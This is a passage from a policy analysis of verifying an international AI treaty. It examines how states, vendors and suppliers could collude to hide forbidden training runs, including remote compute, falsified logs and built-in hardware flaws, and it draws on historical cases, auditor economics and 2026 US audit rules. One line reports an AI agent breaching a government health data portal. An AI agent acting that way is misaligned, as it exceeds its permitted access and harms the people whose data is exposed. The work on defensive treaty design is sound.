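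The German and Soviet governments did not trust each other. In October 1923, when their militaries were already cooperating, the Communist International in Moscow backed a planned revolution in Germany. But both countries resented Poland, which held land that each had lost, and each had something the other's army wanted. Poland and France had the most to fear from a rearmed Germany. France had inspectors in Germany, but they had no access to Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, where German pilots trained.

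The Soviet Union was not one of Germany's inspectors and had no duty to report what it saw, so the case shows a treaty member hiding violations with an outsider's help rather than two verifiers covering for each other. It still clearly fails the reporting condition, because the Soviet government could see the violations but gained from keeping quiet, and the governments that would have gained from exposing them could not see them.

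The public learned of the cooperation through the press and insiders. In December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* described German arms production in the Soviet Union and secret shipments of shells to Germany. Some of the information came from Junkers, an aircraft manufacturer that had fallen out with the German army over the company's losses at a factory near Moscow. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, then denounced the cooperation in the German parliament, and the government fell the next day.

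The disclosures did not stop the cooperation. A few days before Scheidemann's speech, the Allies, who wanted better relations with Germany, had agreed to withdraw their inspectors, and they did so as planned at the end of January 1927. Tomka and Kama both began work after that. The sites closed in 1933, after Adolf Hitler came to power and German-Soviet relations deteriorated. Full evidence emerged only when researchers gained access to the German and Soviet archives. In 1941, Germany invaded the Soviet Union with the kinds of forces that the Soviets had helped it develop. The Soviet government had therefore badly underestimated *h*, the harm that its partner's violations would do.

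AI developers could copy this arrangement without sending anyone abroad, by using a distant data centre over a network. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced processors through overseas data centres. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing capacity this way without buying restricted hardware, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. These rentals broke no treaty, because none limits AI training, but a state bound by such a limit could use the same method to train a forbidden model where inspectors had no access.

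### What outsiders could see of a joint exemption

Suppose an AI treaty caps the size of training runs and requires safety tests for both military and civilian models. The United States and China control all six layers of verification, and each mainly monitors the other. They secretly agree that each may train oversized military models without safety tests, and both tell the other members that every large data centre has complied. The two powers are colluding to hide violations, because the treaty forbids these runs. If the treaty had openly exempted military models, the exemption would have been self-serving rule-writing instead.

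Brazil, a member of the treaty that holds no layer, would see very little.

| Layer | What the two powers would know | What Brazil could see |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed logs of the forbidden jobs | Only a summary that the powers choose to publish |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Nothing |
| Analog sensors | Power use that the declared work cannot explain | Perhaps a large new building in satellite images |
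| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff to the official channel | Only what an insider leaks outside that channel |
| Interviews of personnel | Answers that reveal the runs | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |
| National intelligence | What each power's spies learn about the other | Only what Brazil's own services discover |

For the technical layers of verification, Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices that the participating states have vetted together, and analysis that keeps models, data and code confidential. These features let rivals inspect each other without stealing secrets. But if only two states vet the devices and read the results, everyone else has to trust their account of what the devices recorded. Brazil, for example, could see from satellite images that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing. A country that makes chips, or the machines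 for producing them, could count its deliveries, but it wouldn't know what the chips were computing either.

The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe are also deliberately narrow and non-public. An American engineer who reported a forbidden run through the official channel would be reporting it to an office controlled by the two governments that had agreed to hide it. To inform Brazil, she would have to go to a journalist or a foreign embassy, which could expose her to prosecution for revealing military secrets.

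National intelligence is the only layer that Brazil could operate without either power's permission. But as Baker and colleagues note, its findings are harder for third parties to verify. Brazil could not easily check an American report that China was complying. If Brazil's own spies discovered the forbidden runs, both powers would deny it, and other states could not easily check the accusation. Publishing the evidence might reveal Brazil's sources, just as the United States feared exposing its own when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile.

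A certificate of compliance would therefore give Brazil strong evidence about whether one power is cheating alone, but none about whether the two have exempted each other. Suppose Brazil thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China alone is cheating, and expects the United States to detect and report such cheating nine times out of ten. If the United States instead certifies that China is complying, the chance falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent. Suppose Brazil also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the two powers have exempted each other. They would issue the same certificate whether they had or not, so Brazil should still put that chance at 20 per cent.

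A violation that disadvantages third states can make silence worthwhile for two rivals that would otherwise report each other. A serious objection to the scenario is that each power would probably fear the other's secret military models more than anything Brazil might build. But hiding the runs could also preserve both powers' lead over everyone else. In the repeated-game example, B gained 5 a year from its own cheating and lost 6 from A's, so B did better to expose A. If the two secret programmes also keep A and B ahead of other states, and this is worth 3 a year to B, silence brings B 5 + 3 − 6, or 2 a year. At *δ* = 0.9 that is worth 20 in total, more than the 12 that B would gain from exposure.

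The arrangement would still be fragile. If one power's programme pulled far ahead, the other would lose its reason to stay silent. A new government could also reveal the exemption to embarrass its predecessor, although it would then have to give up its own programme or defend it in public.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

The talks between Washington and Beijing are far from producing such a treaty. The two governments have announced no limits on training and no system for verifying them, so they have no treaty violations to hide from others. Nothing in the public record suggests they are using the talks to conceal anything.

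The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the dialogue is about AI's risks and benefits. The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the two sides had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

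Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects the planned US-China AI incident channel to cover AI agents that break into websites or other internet resources in either country. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Such a system would make each government disclose problems it might otherwise keep secret. But incidents can also affect countries outside the dialogue. According to Australia, VOA notes, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there.

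Bessent said on 10 November that the governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent described an understanding on human control of military decisions, but TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor that understanding.

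The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. As of early December, no public account of that round seems to have appeared.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Washington issued restrictions on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected to them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Nuti's account of the Cold War, the superpowers cooperated once each had to accept that it was vulnerable to the other. The United States and China may not have reached that point, because both still hope to win the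 AI race.

China has also said that it does not want a purely bilateral system. When asked in September whether the U.S.-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This policy statement does not settle who would hold the verification layers of a future treaty.

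### The case for starting with two powers

An AI treaty might still do best to begin with the United States and China alone. The strongest reason is that they control most of the world's computing power for AI. The largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips for months, and few other countries could run one on their own. A treaty that left out either country would miss much of the danger. Together, the two could limit most of the largest runs even if nobody else joined.

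Two governments can also agree faster than twenty. The superpowers settled the central article of the NPT between themselves before they presented a joint text to other states. By contrast, the Soviet Union alone blocked the five-country agreement on whaling observers. Speed matters more for AI than it did for whaling, because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate might limit systems that developers have long since surpassed.

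Having fewer members also reduces the opportunities to steal secrets. Suppose each foreign government that inspects American data centres has a 5 per cent chance of letting model designs leak. The risk is 5 per cent if China is the only inspector, but with five governments whose leaks are independent, it rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Both powers might therefore accept more intrusive inspections from each other than from a large group, which would make cheating by either one alone easier to detect.

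If the main danger is that one great power secretly races ahead of the other, a strict treaty between the two could protect a third state such as Brazil better than a loose treaty in which Brazil had a vote. It would protect Brazil much less if both powers wanted the same exemption. The small membership that keeps model designs from leaking would also leave fewer officials able to reveal the exemption, and Brazil would not receive the verification readings.

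A two-power treaty could admit other states later and give them their own layer of verification, but its founders would have less reason to agree to this once they were used to controlling the evidence. In the NPT negotiations, states outside the inner circle won their changes before the treaty opened for signature, when the superpowers still needed them to join. Third states would have similar leverage over an AI treaty only if the two powers needed something from them, such as chip-making equipment, data centre sites or help with enforcement.

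## A host state and the neutral vendor it chooses

Two rival powers could try to reassure everyone else by hiring a neutral vendor, a company from a country with no stake in their rivalry, to run some of the monitoring. But the vendor could still depend on one of them for income, because the state that hosts a monitored data centre may also be its customer.

Suppose state A hires a firm from a small neutral country to watch a data centre on A's territory. The firm doesn't care whether A or its rival B leads in AI, but it does care whether A renews the contract. Its independence from A depends on who picks it, who pays it, who can end its contract and who sees its raw data. If A controls the first three, the firm needs A's goodwill. But if B receives a copy of every sensor reading, the firm can't protect A by staying silent about what the readings show.

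This section is about willing collusion, in which the vendor conceals a violation because it gains from it. A host could also threaten the vendor's staff or secretly own the vendor. Better pay and fairer selection would do little to prevent either.

### What honesty would cost

The standard economic model of this problem, from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), has three parties: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The agent's output depends on effort and on working conditions, and the principal can observe neither. In good conditions the agent can produce an ordinary output with little effort and keep the benefit. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that conditions are good and sometimes learns nothing. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it by claiming to have learned nothing.

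The agent will share some of his benefit in return for that claim, and Tirole assumes that the two can make and keep such a deal. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for her proof as the agent's best offer for hiding it would be worth to her. That amount may be less than the agent is willing to spend, because a bribe or favour can be worth less to her than he spends on it. The principal can also change the agent's contract so that he gains less from concealment and therefore has less to share.

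The treaty body, which represents the members, is the principal, the host is the agent, and the vendor is the supervisor. Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to the host, and each dollar the host spends on secret favours is worth 60 cents to the vendor. The host can then offer favours worth up to $600 million to the vendor. To match that, a treaty body with $200 million a year would have to promise the vendor its entire budget for three years in return for a single report of a violation.

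The body would rarely have to pay the reward. If the host has a 2 per cent chance each year of attempting such a run, the expected cost is only $12 million a year. But the vendor has to believe that the body would pay the full $600 million. A domestic regulator could fund the reward by fining the violator, whereas a treaty body has no reliable way to collect from a state.

A state can also buy the vendor's silence more cheaply than a private briber could. If A needs more computing equipment anyway, it can order from the vendor's parent company instead of a competitor, at almost no extra cost. The order looks like ordinary trade, and the vendor gets the full value of the order.

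State B might be able to outbid A. If the run would cost B $5 billion in lost advantage, a $600 million reward would be worth paying. But the vendor would then profit greatly from accusing A, and A would claim that B had bought the accusation. In Tirole's model, the supervisor cannot forge evidence, but a vendor that writes the software for interpreting a sensor's data may well be able to. B would also offer the reward only if it wanted the violation exposed, so this doesn't help when both states would rather keep it hidden.

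In Tirole's model, the supervisor has no reason to hide evidence that helps the agent, so a vendor will always hand over readings that clear the host. A treaty could therefore require proof of compliance and treat missing readings as suspicious. This rule works only if the vendor cannot fake a clean reading. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a violation, the vendor disguises every violation as a sensor failure, and sensors fail innocently 5 per cent of the time. Readings then go missing with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent, and 69 per cent of the missing readings conceal a violation.

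### The value of the next contract

A host can reward silence without paying a bribe, by renewing the vendor's contract. Suppose the contract brings the vendor a profit of $2 million a year. With *δ* = 0.9, the discount factor from the earlier repeated-game examples, a contract that the host keeps renewing is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9), or $20 million. If reporting a violation would end the contract, the vendor gains $20 million by keeping quiet.

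Suppose the vendor would lose $100 million in fines and other business if someone exposed its silence. A 10 per cent chance of exposure has an expected cost of $10 million, less than the $20 million at stake, so it does not deter the vendor. A 25 per cent chance has an expected cost of $25 million, which is enough to deter it. The threshold for deterrence is 20 per cent. If exposure would also end the contract before the vendor had earned anything from it, the threshold falls to 20/120, or about 17 per cent, so a 10 per cent chance is still too low and a 25 per cent chance is still enough.

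These percentages are chances of exposure, which can be much lower than chances of detection. If B's instruments would detect half of the violations that the vendor hides, but B would report only 30 per cent of those, the chance of exposure is 15 per cent. That is low enough for the vendor to gain by keeping quiet, even though B would detect half of the violations.

Delay weakens the deterrent too. A loss of $100 million that arrives in ten years costs the vendor only about $35 million today at *δ* = 0.9. The chance of exposure would then have to exceed 57 per cent to deter the vendor. Evidence that Japanese and Soviet whaling inspectors had been complicit reached the International Whaling Commission 37 years after the observer scheme began, far too late to deter anyone on board.

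The vendor must also have $100 million to lose. A specialist firm worth $30 million can lose only that much before it goes bankrupt, so even a 25 per cent chance of exposure costs its owners an expected $7.5 million. A large company has more to lose, but it is also more likely to sell the host other things.

### Does a second monitor help?

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) adds a second monitor to Tirole's three parties. An internal auditor may collude with the manager, while an external auditor costs more but does not collude. The principal doesn't have to send in the external auditor every time, because the risk of a visit makes collusion dangerous for the internal auditor.

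In the renewal example, a 25 per cent chance of exposure deters the vendor. Suppose an honest outside inspection costs $3 million and always uncovers a vendor's concealment. Sending inspectors at random a quarter of the time provides that chance and costs $750,000 on average. But Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the external auditor is honest. A treaty's members would first have to find such an auditor, and they hired a neutral vendor because that was difficult.

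*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) compares a single regulator who learns everything about a firm with two corruptible regulators who each learn a part. Neither of the two knows what the other has found, so neither can be sure how much its own silence is worth to the firm. This weakens both in any secret bargain with the firm, so the government can keep them honest for less than it would have to pay a single regulator.

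Adding monitors can by itself make collusion more expensive. Suppose a host would pay up to 100 to hide a forbidden run, and the treaty body promises a reward to the first monitor that exposes it. With one monitor, the reward must exceed 100 to outbid the host. With two monitors, either of which could expose the run, the host must pay each at least the value of the reward. A reward of 51 is then enough, because the host would have to pay 102. With four monitors, a reward of 26 is enough.

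The reduction holds only if each monitor can prove the violation alone and the monitors bargain separately. If proof requires both sets of readings, the host needs to bribe only one monitor, so separation makes collusion cheaper. If the monitors bargain together, they give up only 51 by staying silent, because the treaty pays a single reward, and the host can easily offer the pair more than that.

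The two vendors also need different sources of income. If A awards both contracts, it can influence both vendors with one remark about next year's renewals. A second neutral firm satisfies this assumption only if someone other than A hires it.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best test of taking auditor selection and payment away from the audited party comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for some plants and not others.

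The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Repeat measurements that auditors knew to expect | None | Independent staff re-measured a random sample of readings |
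| Bonus for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The fixed fee covered the cost of taking proper measurements. Technical staff did the repeat measurements, or back-checks, by visiting a plant soon after the auditor and testing for the same pollutants. The researchers also took measurements at plants under the usual system, to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups.

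Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, as the reported lengths of Japan's sperm whales had clustered just above the minimum length.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants where the reform applied, so differences in skill or character between auditors cannot explain the result.

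Plants in the reformed group responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A treaty that adopted only one could not count on the same result. Some dishonest auditors may have been trying to please the plant that hired them, while others may have skipped measurements that their fees did not cover. Both problems follow from letting the plant choose and pay its auditor, but central payment could fix the second even if the plant still chose.

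### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings offer evidence about the effect of payment alone, in a business whose customers care about its reputation. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. So for about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

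Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. An agency that works for the issuer may also learn more about it, so the higher ratings could be accurate, but better information would not obviously produce that pattern. The study found no secret agreements, and S&P could have raised its ratings without one. A vendor at a data centre could likewise become a little more forgiving with each ambiguous reading, without deciding to conceal a violation.

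### What a sovereign host can refuse

Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to accept an auditor it had not chosen, but a treaty body needs a state's consent, which the state can withdraw. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency lets states object to particular inspectors. If state A can reject vendors under an AI treaty, random assignment does much less to keep them independent, because a vendor that reports A's violation may never work in A again.

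The number of vendors matters too. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so an auditor who lost one customer could find others. An AI treaty might cover a few dozen large data centres in two countries, with perhaps three firms able to monitor them. Each firm would expect to deal with the same host repeatedly, and could lose half its market if it lost access to one country.

Factories also had less to offer than governments do. A plant could pay an auditor or recommend him to other plants, while a government can also grant licences, tax relief or access to its whole market, and it can give such benefits to the vendor's home country instead of the vendor. Paying the vendor from a central pool removes the fee as an inducement but leaves the others in place.

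Back-checks would need a different design for AI training. A factory that keeps running will usually emit much the same smoke a few weeks later, but a forbidden training run may be over by then. The nearest equivalent is to re-run declared jobs on a trusted cluster, which can expose a false declaration but not an undeclared job. Checking for undeclared jobs would require a second set of sensors that recorded at the same time as the vendor's.

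The plants also cleaned up because they feared the regulator. If a host state expects no serious penalty, more truthful reports may not change its behaviour. Gujarat is therefore good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, but much weaker evidence that a state would respond to honest reports as the plants did.

### Suppliers that profit from the host's purchases

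A company that mainly sells equipment to the host could lose far more than a monitoring fee by reporting the host's violations. Suppose a chip designer earns $2 billion a year in profit from customers in state A, and its chips also produce the logs that would reveal A's violations. If reporting them would cost the designer even one year of that profit, it saves $2 billion by staying silent. If it has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to deter it.

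The same applies to a manufacturer of network taps or power sensors that also sells servers, cooling equipment or cloud services. Even if it gave the monitoring devices away, it could still depend on the host for other sales. A rule against paying for favourable results would not cover those sales, because they are ordinary purchases.

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. Their remedies are mostly technical, such as highly vetted, open-source designs for the security features and a way to check a scanned chip against its published design. These reduce what a supplier can hide. If a supplier had no control over the readings after installation, the host state could not pay it to withhold them, but the supplier could still build in a flaw before delivery that inspectors failed to find.

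In another design, the host does not choose the operator. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The state under inspection first runs its computations privately, on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, each of which identifies a piece of data without revealing it. The state later brings the data to the neutral centre, where the commitments show whether it is the original data. The verifier's tests then run on the data there, and each side sees only the results. The verifier can also keep its tests secret so that the inspected state cannot prepare a model to pass them.

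Some of this already works on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. They used a type of protected computing that recent Nvidia chips support. Harack warns that the designers of this technology did not build it to withstand a determined great power, and he expects a more robust system to take a few years of research and engineering.

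Under joint oversight, neither state alone can reward or dismiss the people who run the neutral centre. But the commitments come from hardware at the original site. If the hardware's supplier has let the host run some jobs without producing commitments, the neutral centre will receive a consistent record with those jobs missing. The centre therefore needs either a trustworthy hardware supplier or another layer of verification, such as power sensors, that would reveal the missing jobs.

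### Who chooses the auditor in the 2026 AI rules

No AI treaty has yet appointed a vendor, but several American rules adopted in 2026 provide for outside auditors of AI companies. These rules mostly let the company choose its auditor.

Six companies agreed in the White House accord of 29 September to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety controls, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An independent committee of each company's own board receives the findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

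The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor could, for example, review safety controls it helped to design, or accept a scope too narrow to include the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the published text does omit these details.

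Illinois went further with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the only one of three state laws on advanced AI that requires annual independent audits; the other two are California's and New York's. The requirement begins in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

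Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer itself must "annually retain a third party" to perform the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. But the audit provisions do not mention reappointment. A developer that disliked one year's findings could apparently hire someone else the next year without altering any fee, so the auditor would still have to consider its chances of renewal.

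The Act doesn't define "financial interest" either. A shareholding presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract between the same two companies would, even though the contract could matter more to the auditor than the audit fee.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who later wanted to defend a disputed finding might therefore have few notes. The finished report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it but must generally explain why.

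The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act's requirements, which include complying with a safety framework the developer wrote. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity. A treaty would have to cover some of that activity, because a government could otherwise exempt its own military models by making them lawful.

A California bill to regulate AI auditors became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that from 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. An auditor may not take a job if any financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assess its own earlier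 work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

These rules define independence more broadly than the Illinois provision, since a business interest can disqualify an auditor as well as a financial one. But neither AB 1405 nor its companion law, SB 813, requires a company to have an audit, and a company that wants one can choose among the registered auditors. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials, and Mondaq notes that an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm. Companies therefore have a reason to seek audits and to prefer auditors who are likely to give them a favorable report.

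Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not let industry "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under all three sets of rules, someone outside the company will do the audit, but the company can still choose the auditor. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to move some of the deadlines forward by about a year. In the same order, he raised the possibility of placing state-credentialed auditors inside AI companies.

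A company can choose very different kinds of organizations to work inside it. Anthropic, for example, recently selected both Accenture, a large consulting company, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

| | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | No publication requirement |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | A report that the developer has redacted |
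| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Publication rights more limited than METR's |

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but thinks pooled or government sources should eventually fund it. Pooled funding would resemble Gujarat's central payment, but Anthropic could still choose whom the pool paid unless evaluators were randomly assigned.

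On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on the minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wanted evaluators to have no owners or governors from the leading AI companies, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with those companies. A large consulting firm, or a chip maker under a treaty, would find the last condition hardest to meet.

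METR's position is stronger. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking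 significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms appear to have come from hard bargaining.

METR's publication rights make it harder to keep its findings quiet, and its separate funding means Anthropic doesn't pay it. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which is valuable because METR studies the most advanced models. An evaluator that fears losing that access has a reason to be lenient.

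## Choosing the parties and vendors of an AI treaty

The reporting condition requires one party that can see a violation and also has a motive to report it. An evaluator like METR can see a great deal inside an AI company but may have a reason to be lenient. A state like Brazil may have every reason to report a violation but no way to see it. Before anyone signs, a treaty's designers can list the violations they fear and mark which parties could see each one and which would be harmed by it. If no party has both marks, the condition isn't met for that violation, however many instruments record it.

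A party gets the "sees" mark only if its evidence of a violation could convince other governments. It gets the "loses" mark only if staying silent would leave it worse off overall, after counting the violations of its own that others tolerate and everything it would risk by speaking up.

### Four violations and five parties

Suppose great powers A and B monitor each other's data centres with network taps and spies. A smaller state hosts large data centres for foreign customers, and it chose and pays the vendor that runs the sensors there. The vendor sends A and B a monthly summary. The treaty's other members form a coalition that controls no layer of verification.

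| Violation | A | B | Host state | Vendor | Other states | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided breakout by A | Sees | Sees and loses | Loses | Neither | Loses | Yes, by B alone |
| Excess training by both A and B | Sees | Sees | Loses | Neither | Loses | No |
| Joint military exemption for A and B | Sees | Sees | Loses | Neither | Loses | No |
| Host falsifies its logs | Loses | Loses | Sees | Sees | Loses | No |

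Verification covers only the breakout, a forbidden run that would put A far ahead, and it depends entirely on B. If B's taps fail, or its government stays quiet because it wants a trade deal at the time, no one else will report the run.

Excess training and the joint exemption have the same marks, but A and B are less likely to stay silent about excess training. They have made no agreement about it, and if A's programme grows much larger than B's, B starts to lose on balance and the violation becomes covered. The joint exemption also gives both powers a lead over everyone else, which is a further reason to keep quiet.

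If the host falsifies its logs, the vendor can see that they don't match its own sensor data, but it could lose the contract for reporting the mismatch. A and B would gladly expose a secret programme there, but they receive only the vendor's summary.

Designers who disagree about a mark can replace it with a probability. If B has a 90 per cent chance of detecting A's forbidden run and an 80 per cent chance of reporting what it detects, it exposes 72 per cent of such runs. Giving the coalition a layer that detects only half of these runs, but reports 95 per cent of what it detects, would cut the share that nobody exposes from 28 to about 15 per cent, provided the coalition's failures are unrelated to B's.

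A treaty designer can close a gap in verification by letting a party that would lose from cheating monitor for it, or by changing the incentives of a party that can already detect it.

### A layer for the states that would be harmed

The most direct remedy for excess training and the joint exemption is to let the coalition monitor A and B. The two powers would object that this exposes their secrets, but some readings are much less sensitive than others. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that an observer who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second may be able to extract the data it is processing. Aggregated power figures don't carry the same risk, but they still allow a good estimate of how much computing took place.

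The coalition could therefore receive daily power totals from every large data centre in A and B. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70 per cent of the computing, the coalition would know that something was missing but not what, so the treaty would have to require A and B to explain the rest.

Coalition members could also track chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another, TSMC, has about 90 per cent of the market for advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. Most of these firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Those countries' governments could compare the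 number of chips shipped with the number declared, which might expose a hidden data centre. This would work less well against China, which is developing its own supply chain, and it would not reveal declared chips being used for a forbidden run.

The coalition can also lose its motive to report discrepancies. Many of its members would depend on A or B for trade or military protection, and either power could ask them to overlook one. A designer should therefore look for members with different patrons, preferably including one or two that have no patron.

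### Random assignment instead of fixed pairs

The Soviet Union and Japan inspected each other's whaling, so each could retaliate if the other's observers reported honestly. Assigning inspectors by lottery makes such mutual inspection unlikely. If a separate draw assigns each of nine treaty members an inspector from one of the other eight, the chance that two given members inspect each other in the same year is 1 in 64.

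Rotation also makes silence less valuable. In the earlier repeated-game example, B gained 2 a year from mutual tolerance, which was worth 20 in total at *δ* = 0.9. If A and B inspected each other only every eighth year, and B benefited from tolerance only in those years, tolerance would be worth about 3.5 in total. B would gain much more by exposing A, which is worth 12.

Assigning inspectors by lottery makes no difference in a treaty with only two members, because each can only inspect the other. With three members, A and B would still be assigned to inspect each other a quarter of the time. A larger pool makes this less likely, but it doesn't help if every candidate wants the same violation to continue, or if members are lenient towards everyone because any other member might inspect them next year.

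Rotation also takes more governments inside each data centre, and each one adds to the risk of a leak.

### Evidence that goes to everyone

A treaty can also automate reporting so that whoever reads the instruments can't choose to stay silent. In one version of Harack and colleagues' scheme, the inspected state, the verifier and a credible third party each supply a system that makes cryptographic commitments about the same network traffic. If the commitments don't match, the systems alert all parties.

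If the host deletes a forbidden job from its record, its commitments no longer match those of the other two systems, and every treaty member learns this at the same time as the vendor. The alert reveals no trade secrets because only the host's own system keeps readable data. Treaty members can therefore detect falsified logs, as long as the traffic passes through all three systems and no single supplier has compromised them.

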